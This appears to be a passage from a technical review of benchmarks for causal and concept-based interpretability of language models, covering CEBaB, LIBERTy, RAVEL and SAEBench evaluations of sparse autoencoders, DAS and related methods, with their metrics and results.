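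The S-Learner barely improved with the extra texts, so Wu and colleagues infer that the proxies gained from an explicit counterfactual objective, not from more data. That comparison is weak evidence, because an S-Learner reduces each review to four labels and has little capacity to learn anything else. Removing the interchange loss from the hidden-state proxy, while keeping the rest of its training, is a better test. This raised the proxy's L2 distance for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79, worse than the earlier best.

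One of their baselines, a training review picked at random regardless of its labels, also changes how the cosine column should be read. Its cosine distance for BERT was 0.53, lower than the earlier best, INLP's 0.59, and it beat the earlier best for the other three classifiers too. For example, suppose the classifier is certain that a review has four stars and that its edited version has two, while a random review gets five. The true effect is (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) and the predicted effect is (0, 0, 0, −1, 1). Both remove the probability from four stars, so the cosine distance is only 0.5, even though the baseline predicts a rise and the classifier's rating falls. A distance near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about the concept. The proxies trained on human edits are well below that level.

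### Whether explaining the proxy explains the original

The scores show that a proxy can predict how the original classifier responds to unseen edits, but the proxy's internal structure is much weaker evidence about the original. Service occupies a known slice of the hidden-state proxy because training put it there. When Wu and colleagues swapped the same slices in the untrained copy, which is BERT itself, the L2 distance was 0.80 and the cosine distance 0.86, so BERT evidently does not keep the four aspects in those slices. Even the trained proxy does not fully separate the aspects. Setting food to unknown weakened the correlation between food and the predicted rating by 57.5% but also changed the correlations for other aspects.

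Wu and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by deploying the proxy instead of the original model. The hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa, trained on human edits, predicted star ratings about as well as RoBERTa did, with a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy that weights every rating equally) of 0.71 against 0.70. Its explanations were also more accurate for its own predictions than for RoBERTa's, with L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.47. This works for someone who can change models, but not for someone who has to account for decisions the original has already made, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can disagree about individual reviews.

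### Counterfactuals written by a language model

A proxy also has to be retrained for every classifier, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage. An edited review can be used with any classifier. Showing ChatGPT three example edits reduced its average error on CEBaB only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30. A much smaller model, T5, reached 0.28 after training on CEBaB's human edits, and averaging the effects of ten T5 edits reduced the error to 0.24.

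Generating text for every explanation is slow, so Gat and colleagues also used ChatGPT's edits to train a matching method. Its encoder is trained to place a review close to its own counterfactuals and to reviews with suitable labels, and far from edits that changed the wrong aspect. The method then uses the nearest real review with the new value in place of an edited one. Its error was 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the Approx baseline. The error fell to 0.09 when they added the human edits to the pool of candidates, so the encoder could identify a good counterfactual, but the ordinary pool seldom contained one.

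### LIBERTy: a change that carries through to its effects

Toker and colleagues question what success on CEBaB shows. They object to its short texts and to its four concepts, which have no effects on one another. They also argue that its human edits are only a proxy for the counterfactuals that matter. Crowdworkers and language models both change as few words as possible, so a language model can score well by imitating human editing. Two of the four LIBERTy researchers, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, also worked on the 2023 study whose main result they now question.

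LIBERTy starts from an explicit causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and a random noise term. In the dataset about nurses, for example, the equation for the department is

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

with the result kept between 0 and 3. Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, race is 0 for African American, and departments 1 and 2 are intensive care and psychiatry. One example in the dataset is James, an African American psychiatric nurse. If his noise term is 0.8, the equation gives 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing the gender to female while keeping the noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care.

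A CEBaB edit would have changed the gender and left the department unchanged. LIBERTy holds the noise fixed but changes other concepts if the equations require it, so the measured effect of gender includes its indirect effect through the department.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, then writes both texts from the two lists of concept values. It also receives a persona (invented facts about the person) and a template for the text's structure, which are the same for both texts. Toker and colleagues turn off random sampling so that the same instructions always produce the same text.

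| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with HR | No, verbal or physical violence | Gender, age, race, years in nursing, license, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A patient's forum post | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | An applicant's personal statement | Three levels of quality | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

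The texts average between 310 and 351 words. In the disease dataset, the label comes first in the causal order because the illness causes the symptoms.

### Which methods lead, and by how much

The five explained models are DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen2.5, which Toker and colleagues fine-tuned on each task, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted. They report the mean of CEBaB's three distances and a new measure, order-faithfulness, based on a condition that Gat and colleagues had proposed: an explanation should rank one change above another only if its true effect is larger. For two concept changes to the same text, and for each possible label, the measure checks whether

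sign(effect₁ − effect₂) = sign(prediction₁ − prediction₂)

and reports the share of cases in which the signs agree. Suppose a better degree raises an applicant's probability of the top label by 0.30 and more experience raises it by 0.10. Predictions of 0.06 and 0.01 get the sizes wrong but the order right. The measure suits methods whose scores are on an arbitrary scale.

Most of the methods are forms of matching. Here they average over the three closest texts that have the new concept value, and they differ in how they define closeness. The results below are averages over the datasets, and the error for two of the explained models is shown separately.

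| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness | Error, DeBERTa | Error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the label | **0.34** | **0.74** | **0.16** | **0.48** |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
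| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (linear concept erasure) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

LEACE deletes a concept from the activations, and its row covers only the disease dataset and the three fine-tuned models.

Even the best method is far from perfect scores of 0 and 1, and its average overstates how well it works. It finds matches with a DeBERTa encoder fine-tuned to predict the dataset's label, which is nearly the same as the DeBERTa model that the method explains so well. For GPT-4o, its lead over the next method shrinks to 0.04, and on GPT-4o's CV ratings, Gemini's edits had a lower error (0.43 against 0.50). The same idea did not work on CEBaB, where Gat and colleagues found that matching with an encoder fine-tuned on star ratings had an error of 0.66, the same as choosing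 a random review with the new value.

The ranking of language-model edits also reversed. Toker and colleagues attribute this to Gemini editing by its own assumptions, without having seen data from LIBERTy's causal model, while matching retrieves texts which that model produced. This is plausible for the nurses, since Gemini had no data showing that in this invented world a change of gender may move someone to another department. But five of the seven symptoms in the disease dataset affect no other symptom, so editing one usually requires no change to the others, and Gemini's edits had their highest average error there (0.67). The prompt is not the main cause either. On the CV data, telling Gemini to keep all the other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the prompt used in the main experiments, which is too small a gain to close the gap.

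The measures may account for part of the reversal. A matched text differs from the original in many ways, so it usually changes the model's output and benefits from the same arithmetic that gave random reviews a cosine distance near 0.5. A small edit may barely change the output, which makes the direction of the predicted effect mostly noise. LIBERTy has no random-match baseline that would show how much this matters. Order-faithfulness avoids the problem because subtracting one effect from another cancels the original output. Matching leads on that measure too, but the measure probably penalizes ties. Gemini's edits scored 0.10 for Llama on the disease data, far below chance. Many equal predicted effects would explain that score more easily than nearly every ranking being backwards.

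### The cost of synthetic texts

To get exact counterfactuals, LIBERTy uses texts generated by GPT-4o instead of human writing, and GPT-4o is also one of the models under study. Its applicants explicitly state their age, race and socioeconomic background, which few real applicants do. A method that easily finds such statements might struggle with texts that only hint at these traits. When 13 annotators checked a sample, they could find or infer 94.2% of the intended concept values overall, but only 84.7% in the CVs. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as an original and its counterfactual.

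The counterfactual texts can also differ from the originals in ways that no concept requires. In one pair, the new post removes a single symptom, slight weakness, but also adds a sentence about the patient's satisfaction with her work. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, so by their definition the symptom's effect includes the effect of the extra sentence. This reasoning doesn't justify the stray changes that human editors made in CEBaB, but both kinds of change cause much the same practical problem for a method that tries to predict the effect of the concept alone.

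Toker and colleagues respond to the criticism that the datasets are artificial by arguing that an explanation has to be faithful to the model, not to the world, so the equations need not be realistic. This justifies using the measured effects as a reference, but it does not guarantee that the same methods would perform best on texts written by people. The reversals between CEBaB and LIBERTy are a reason to doubt that they would.

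LIBERTy also does not include a causal proxy model, so the advantage of these models remains untested there. Toker and colleagues excluded counterfactual pairs from the training data because real applications rarely have them, but a causal proxy model trained on sampled pairs would have needed only ordinary texts with concept labels.

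## RAVEL: changing one fact about an entity and leaving the others alone

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests claims about where in a model a concept lies, which CEBaB and LIBERTy don't do because they score predictions about the model's output. A method has to pick out the part of an activation that carries one fact about an entity, and interchange interventions then test whether swapping that part changes only that fact. Huang and colleagues compared methods including an SAE and DAS, so the evidence about which of those two does better starts with RAVEL.

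### One swap and six questions

Suppose a researcher has used some method to find a "continent" feature in Llama2-7B and copies its value from Tokyo to Paris. RAVEL lists six attributes of every city, and each one supplies a question to ask about Paris after the swap:

| Attribute | Value for Paris | Required answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Country | France | France |
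| Language | French | French |
| Latitude | 49 | 49 |
| Longitude | 2 | 2 |
| Time zone | Europe/Paris | Europe/Paris |

If the feature also encodes Tokyo's country, the model gives the required continent but the wrong country. The time zone is an awkward case because the required answer still begins with "Europe" after the continent has changed to Asia.

The source text can mention an entity without prompting the model for any of its attributes. In one test item from Huang and colleagues, the base is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source is a Wikipedia fragment, "in what is now southern Vancouver". The model should answer "Canada" if the country feature is swapped, and still answer "Japan" if any other feature is. The expected next word in the source is "Island", not a country, so the test works only if the activation for Vancouver encodes the country anyway.

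### Entities, prompts and the filter for known facts

The dataset covers five entity types and 23 attributes. The last two columns describe the smaller version that Huang and colleagues used to test methods on Llama2-7B.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Entities kept | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 800 | 97.1% |
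| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 600 | 94.3% |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 600 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 400 | 96.4% |

The attributes differ greatly in how many values they can take. Texture has two values, hard and soft, and continent has six, while longitude has 317 and every verb has its own past tense. Huang and colleagues also chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, while its time zone strongly suggests its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but their values look alike because both are numbers.

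Some prompts are plain sentences, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others imitate a data file, with an entry for a city and a blank where the continent should go. Either kind may start with a few completed examples. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, the record for Seattle gives its latitude as 48 and its longitude as −122. Huang and colleagues accepted any answer within two degrees for these two attributes.

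Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, because no experiment can find where a model stores a fact it hasn't learned, such as a city's continent. This selection also avoids the problem that methods might treat the model's mistakes differently.

RAVEL splits the data in two ways to test two kinds of generalization. The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. For example, a method might learn the continent feature from Paris and Tokyo and then have to apply it to Lima. The context split keeps the entities the same and divides the templates in those proportions, so it tests the method on cities from the training data in new sentences.

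The second task allows a method to memorize. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7 that predicted nearly every attribute with 100% accuracy in new contexts. On new entities, the probes' accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year.

### Cause, Isolation and what a score of 50% means

For each attribute A, RAVEL computes two percentages and averages them:

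Cause(A) = share of swaps of A's feature after which a question about A gets the source's value

Isolation(A) = share of swaps of A's feature after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle(A) = (Cause(A) + Isolation(A)) / 2

Suppose that swapping the continent feature changes the continent in 80% of cases, always changes the time zone, and never affects the other four attributes. The Cause score is then 80%, the Isolation score is 4/5, or 80%, and the Disentangle score is also 80%. The score for cities is the average over their six attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five entity types.

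An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 100%, which gives a Disentangle score of 50%. Slightly less is likely in practice, because the model gets a few of the questions wrong to begin with. Its accuracy averages 95.4% over the five types, so doing nothing should score about 48%. Replacing every fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo would give 100% and 0, which also averages to 50%. Rearranging the definition shows why these opposite failures get the same score:

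Disentangle = 50% + ½ × [Cause − (100% − Isolation)]

The bracket is the rate at which the swap changes the target minus the rate at which it disturbs the other attributes. If the two rates are equal, the bracket is zero, however high or low they are. A score well above 50% therefore means the method is selective. A score below 50% means the swap disturbs the other attributes more often than it makes the intended change.

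This calculation assumes that the two entities have different values. Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so if Paris receives Rome's continent, doing nothing counts as a success. In the version of RAVEL that Mueller and colleagues built into MIB, half of the prompts ask about an attribute other than the one to be changed, so doing nothing should again score about 50%. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, swapped a random subspace on that version and got an average of 61% or 62% for continent, depending on the model, but only 50% or 51% for country. This is probably because two cities share a continent much more often than a country. Huang and colleagues' own results suggest that their pairs seldom share a value. One method that left nearly everything unchanged had a Cause of just 2% for object size, even though that attribute has only four possible values.

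### The methods, and training on both halves of the score

Besides an SAE, DBM and DAS, Huang and colleagues tested two other methods and a baseline that replaces the whole activation. The first method, principal component analysis (PCA), rotates the activation so that the new axes follow the directions in which activations vary most. A linear classifier then selects the axes that best predict the attribute. The second, an adversarial probe, looks for a subspace whose removal makes a linear classifier as bad as possible at predicting the attribute, and treats that subspace as the feature to swap.

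In this experiment, ordinary DBM and DAS train only on questions about the target attribute. When they learn a continent feature, no part of the loss penalises them for changing the language or the country as well. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task versions with the loss

loss(A) = L_Cause(A) + (1/n) × [sum of L_Iso(B) over the n other attributes B]

Both terms are cross-entropies computed after swapping A's feature. L_Cause uses the source's value of A as the correct answer, while L_Iso(B) uses the base's value of B. For a continent feature, training now includes language questions whose correct answer is still "French". The loss weights cause and isolation equally, as the Disentangle score does, so the multi-task methods train on a smooth version of the measure used to rank them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a later use of multi-task DAS to isolate a city's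 language in Llama-3.1-8B. Training pairs about the language outnumbered pairs about the other five attributes by five to one.

### Results for Llama2-7B

All figures are percentages. Cause and Isolation are averages of the results for the five entity types.

| Method | New entities: Cause | Isolation | Disentangle | New contexts: Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
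| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task DBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | **60.1** | 48.2 | 83.0 | **65.6** |

Only DAS and its multi-task version score clearly higher on both splits than doing nothing would. The SAE, the adversarial probe and DBM all fall within about three points of 50%. Each figure comes from a single test run, so the order of these three methods means little.

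Full replacement scores well below the 50% it would get if it transferred every fact. It makes the same swap whichever attribute is the target, so its Cause and Isolation rates describe the same set of answers. On new entities these rates add up to 81%, so at least 19% of the answers match neither entity. Either the swap damaged the computation or the model used tokens that still described the base entity. PCA scored about the same as full replacement, probably because it usually did best when it swapped the largest number of components.

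Multi-task DAS won because of its Isolation score. On new entities, it disturbed the other attributes in 12% of cases, compared with 35% for ordinary DAS and 32% for the SAE. Its Cause score was only 32.5%, lower than ordinary DAS's 47.7% and close to the SAE's 29.2%. The SAE's swaps therefore disturbed an unrelated attribute slightly more often than they changed the intended one.

A score near 50% on a single attribute can result from opposite failures. DBM scored 50.0% on the size of new objects because it changed almost nothing, with a Cause of 2.0% and an Isolation of 98.0%. For the past tense of new verbs, PCA also scored 50.0%, but it changed almost everything, with a Cause of 95.3% and an Isolation of 4.6%.

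The multi-task loss can also leave DAS with very little effect. On new verbs, Cause was 52.3% for ordinary DAS but 8.8% for the multi-task version, whose Disentangle score fell to 49.5%. Verbs are hard in this split because each has its own past tense, so a method must transfer a value that never occurred in training. On the same task with familiar verbs and new contexts, the multi-task version's Cause rose to 26.8%. For cities, where several entities share each country or continent, the multi-task version scored 73.4% on new entities, its best result on that split.

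### The sparse autoencoder in the comparison

Huang and colleagues trained their SAE on a narrow set of data. For each entity type, they took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity from the training set and recorded the activation at the place where they planned to intervene. That is about six activations for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. One pass through the data took about 100 seconds because the SAE learns from stored activations, without running the language model.

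Huang and colleagues then used a linear classifier to choose the features for each attribute. The classifier's penalty on large weights controlled how many features it used, and they tuned this penalty separately for each attribute. The results for new cities were uneven. Each table cell gives the Cause score, then the Isolation score.

| Attribute | SAE | DAS | Multi-task DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
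| Continent | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 70.0 / 40.4 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Language | 5.0 / 91.8 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
| Time zone | 13.6 / 91.1 | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 |

The SAE's swaps for language had almost no effect. Its swaps for country usually worked, but they also disturbed the other attributes about 60% of the time. Tuning may have contributed to this pattern, because if adding features disturbs other attributes more than it helps with the target, the highest possible Disentangle score comes from a set of features that barely affects the answer.

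Several things could explain the SAE's poor result. Its dictionary may contain no separate features for these attributes, or the training set may have been too small for it to learn them. The classifier may also have selected features that predict the attribute without influencing the model's answer. Reconstruction error is a fourth possibility, because this version of the intervention passes the whole activation through the SAE and does not add back what is lost. This was probably a minor problem for cities, since the SAE's Isolation for longitude was 93.3%, not far below the model's normal accuracy of 97.1%, so reconstruction left most answers unchanged.

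Huang and colleagues conclude that methods with counterfactual supervision do well, while methods with features learned without supervision do poorly. They connect this with earlier evidence that separate representations of concepts are hard to learn without labels. Their experiment cannot show that the lack of labels was the cause, because the SAE differed from DAS both in how it learned its features and in how the researchers selected them. Later tests, including *SAEBench* (2025), replaced the classifier with a trained mask.

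DBM's result also complicates the conclusion, because DBM used counterfactual labels and still scored about the same as doing nothing. So these labels were not enough to produce a selective intervention when the available features were individual neurons.

### Attributes that resist separation

Huang and colleagues also measured how often swapping a feature learned for one attribute changes each of the others. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because most time zones in the dataset begin with the name of a continent. Multi-task DAS greatly reduced such side effects and could separate language from continent.

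Even multi-task DAS had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The first pair is probably hard to separate because the country is usually enough to tell which language people speak. Latitude and longitude are not strongly correlated, so their shared numerical format may matter more. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found a similar result on Llama3-8B with a different method, which learned nearly the same subspace for both coordinates.

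All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested had trouble separating the same pairs of facts, even though their training objectives differ. This makes it more likely that the model itself stores these facts together. But all five methods select neurons or linear subspaces of the activation at the same token, so the facts could still be separable elsewhere in the model or in a nonlinear form.

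The Disentangle score partly hides these failures. If swapping latitude always changed longitude but affected nothing else, Isolation would still be 80%, because longitude is only one of five other attributes, and the Disentangle score could be as high as 90%. A method can also avoid side effects by seldom changing the target attribute. On new contexts, multi-task DAS had an Isolation of 90.3% for language, but its Cause was only 20.0%, compared with 54.0% for ordinary DAS.

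Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible, because the model may not keep every attribute separate. For example, a model might look up a city's country and derive its continent from that. Changing the country would then also change the continent, and a method that correctly identified the country feature would lose points for Isolation. Nobody knows how high a fully faithful method would score, so RAVEL can rank methods but cannot show how close any of them is to the highest achievable score.

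### Layers and token positions

Facts become easier to separate over the first half of Llama2-7B's layers. The features that multi-task DAS found for a city's country in the earliest layers did not work for new cities. From layer 8 onwards, swaps changed the country fairly often, and Isolation rose from about 50% at layer 8 to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score was highest. One plausible reason is that the early activations mainly identify the name, which later layers use to look up individual facts. Replacing the name would then change all the facts together.

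The original experiment covers only one language model, and Huang and colleagues advise building a new version of RAVEL when choosing a method for another model. They also intervened only in the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. An attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers, and they expected the best methods to search more widely.

Sun and colleagues addressed the choice of tokens with HyperDAS, which uses a network, called a hypernetwork, to set the parameters of an interchange intervention. Given a description such as "the country of a city", the hypernetwork selects both the tokens and the subspace to swap. With one hypernetwork trained for each entity type, HyperDAS had an average Disentangle score of 84.7% on Llama3-8B, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS at the last token.

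A hypernetwork with access to the question could earn a high score without finding the attribute. It might learn to swap everything when the question concerns the target attribute and nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that reveals the attribute.

For cities with three-token names, their best version usually took the information from the last token of the source name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. Sun and colleagues note that if a method has located a concept, it should read and change the concept at the same place. When they trained the hypernetwork to treat the two inputs symmetrically, its score fell to 76.9%, barely above that of multi-task DAS. A single symmetric network trained on all five entity types scored only 54.8%. It changed the target attribute in only 2% to 22% of cases, depending on the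 entity type, and left the others intact in at least 94%.

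## Publicly released sparse autoencoders tested on RAVEL

Later studies tested SAEs on RAVEL more fairly than the first experiment did. They used publicly released SAEs that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text. To choose which features to swap, they used masks trained on counterfactual outputs instead of a linear classifier.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger used RAVEL to test publicly released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They used only two attributes, a city's country and its continent. Because GPT-2 small is weak at geography, they began each prompt with five completed examples and dropped every city whose country or continent the model still got wrong. They also dropped cities whose names take more than one token, leaving 40 cities. Pairing these gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute. They used a random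 70% of the swaps for training and 20% for testing.

They tested four SAEs. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, and OpenAI's keeps only the *k* largest features. The other two, from Apollo Research, were trained "end to end" (e2e), with a loss that also penalises any change in the language model's output when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. The second of these (e2e+ds) adds a penalty for changes to the activations in later layers. A mask over neurons served as the baseline and DAS as the ceiling. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent.

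| Features | Layer 1, country swaps | Layer 1, continent swaps | Layer 5, country swaps | Layer 5, continent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE (e2e+ds) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE can compete with neurons and that none of the SAEs comes close to DAS. Both neurons and the OpenAI SAE look worse when the accuracies are considered separately. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country changed the country in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. The mask for continent preserved the country in 97% of cases but gave the required continent in only 48%. A country mask that swapped everything and a continent mask that swapped nothing would do about as well, because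 the continent answer is right whenever the two cities are on the same continent. If that is true of a little under half of the pairs, each mask averages about 73% across its two accuracies.

The size of the neuron masks supports this reading. The country mask swapped 89% of the dimensions and the continent mask 12%. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same accuracies as neurons (95% and 51% for country swaps), so it probably didn't separate the two attributes either. DAS was the only method tested that clearly separated them.

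The country mask swapped only about 1.5% of the OpenAI SAE's features, but the contrast with neurons comes mostly from the SAE's sparsity. Almost 98% of the SAE's features were inactive for a typical city, and swapping a feature that is zero for both cities has no effect. Among the active features, the mask swapped about 70%, so the 1.5% figure does not show that information about the country was concentrated in a small group of features.

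The DAS ceiling may be somewhat too high. The test pairs recombine the same 40 cities used in training, and GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so DAS could easily find directions that work only for those cities. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this kind of split to give the SAEs their best chance, but it helps DAS at least as much. RAVEL's original test on new entities is stricter.

### City knowledge after reconstruction

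Some of the SAEs reduced GPT-2 small's accuracy before any swap took place. Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation at the city's name with the SAE's reconstruction and counted how often the model still answered correctly. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on the country prompts, then on the continent prompts.

| SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
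| Bloom | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo (e2e) | 67 / 35 | 83 / 61 |
| Apollo (e2e+ds) | 1 / 0 | 84 / 76 |

Without any edit, the model answers all of these questions correctly, because Chaudhary and Geiger removed the cities it got wrong. The Bloom SAE's low score at layer 1 therefore mainly reflects damage. Reconstruction error predicts this damage poorly. At layer 5, the e2e+ds SAE had more than three times the squared error of OpenAI's, but the model kept 84% of its answers on the country data, compared with 88% for OpenAI's. Chaudhary and Geiger take this as weak evidence that end-to-end training preserves what the model needs.

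At layer 1, almost no knowledge survived reconstruction by the e2e+ds SAE, yet country swaps through the same SAE produced the right country 86% of the time. This is hard to explain because the swap also passes the activation through the SAE, so one of the two measurements may be faulty.

### SAEBench and the ranking of SAE designs

*SAEBench*, which Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues released in 2025, uses RAVEL to rank SAEs against one another, whereas the GPT-2 study compared them with neurons. RAVEL is one of eight evaluations in the suite, which the team applied to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their main comparisons use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

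The SAEBench version covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate. For each SAE, it trains a mask on 7,000 examples. Half of these reward changing the target attribute, and half reward preserving the others. It then computes a score from 0 to 1 on another 3,000 examples. SAEBench also trained DAS and a mask together, and this combination scored 0.87. It was trained for ten passes through the data instead of two because it has more parameters to learn.

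Unlike MIB, this version does not add the reconstruction error back after a swap. Adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, probably because the error still contains information about the original city. Because of these choices, the different model and the smaller set of attributes, the results can't be compared directly with the 48.6% that the SAE scored in the original experiment. The mask may have helped, but nobody has measured its effect separately.

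The Matryoshka SAE did best on RAVEL among SAEs with the usual degree of sparsity, between about 40 and 200 active features per token. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Karvonen and Neel Nanda, both members of the SAEBench team, also worked on it. In one version, the first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The small dictionaries have to learn general concepts because they have no room for specific ones.

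Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, an SAE with 300 features had one that responded to female words, including the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to Lily, because another feature was specific to that name. Similarly, a feature for India could absorb the information that India is in Asia, so that the general Asia feature does not activate. No mask could then change the country without affecting the continent. Reduced absorption may explain the Matryoshka SAE's lead on RAVEL. In a separate test based on the first letters of words, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a design that limits the average number of active features across a batch of tokens.

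Sparsity itself seems to lower RAVEL scores. *SAEBench* reports that scores were highest for SAEs with more than 400 active features, well above the range that researchers usually consider interpretable. It suggests that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active feature. Alternatively, a denser SAE may score higher because it gives the mask more features to combine. In either case, the SAE with the best RAVEL score need not be the easiest for a person to read.

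### Scores of newer SAEs

*SAEBench* plots RAVEL scores for each SAE design without listing the numbers, but later papers give figures for the same test. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU design, in which each feature has a learned threshold and stays at zero below it. Its SAE with about 65,000 features scored 0.706, and the one with about 16,000 scored 0.696. Both scores are well below the 0.87 for DAS.

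More training data has not closed the gap. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.657 on RAVEL, and one trained on 500 million scored 0.641. The training constraint in *C2R* (2026) reduces absorption in BatchTopK SAEs but leaves their RAVEL score about the same, which suggests that absorption is not the main obstacle.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduced a more radical redesign, BeFOND, which has no encoder. An ordinary SAE computes its features in a single step, so two features with similar directions may both respond to the same evidence. BeFOND computes them over several steps, so once one feature accounts for part of the activation, overlapping features have less left to explain. On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND scored higher on RAVEL than BatchTopK,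 Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs. Its score also kept rising as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 features, while the other designs levelled off. Some of the gap between SAEs and DAS therefore comes from how current SAEs infer and learn their features, not only from their lack of labels.

### How reliable the RAVEL score is

Many of these differences are small, so it matters how much scores vary by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations. As one check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds.

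| RAVEL measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| Isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% |

Disentangle varies much less between runs than either of its components. If Cause and Isolation varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The observed value is 0.001, so their errors must almost cancel. This is probably because some runs produce a mask that changes the target more often but also disturbs more of the other attributes. Chanin calculates that, with one run per SAE, two SAEs must differ by about 0.004 in Disentangle, or 0.075 in Cause, for the difference to be meaningful. For the 16,000-feature SAE, whose score varied more, the same formula gives a Disentangle threshold of about 0.012.

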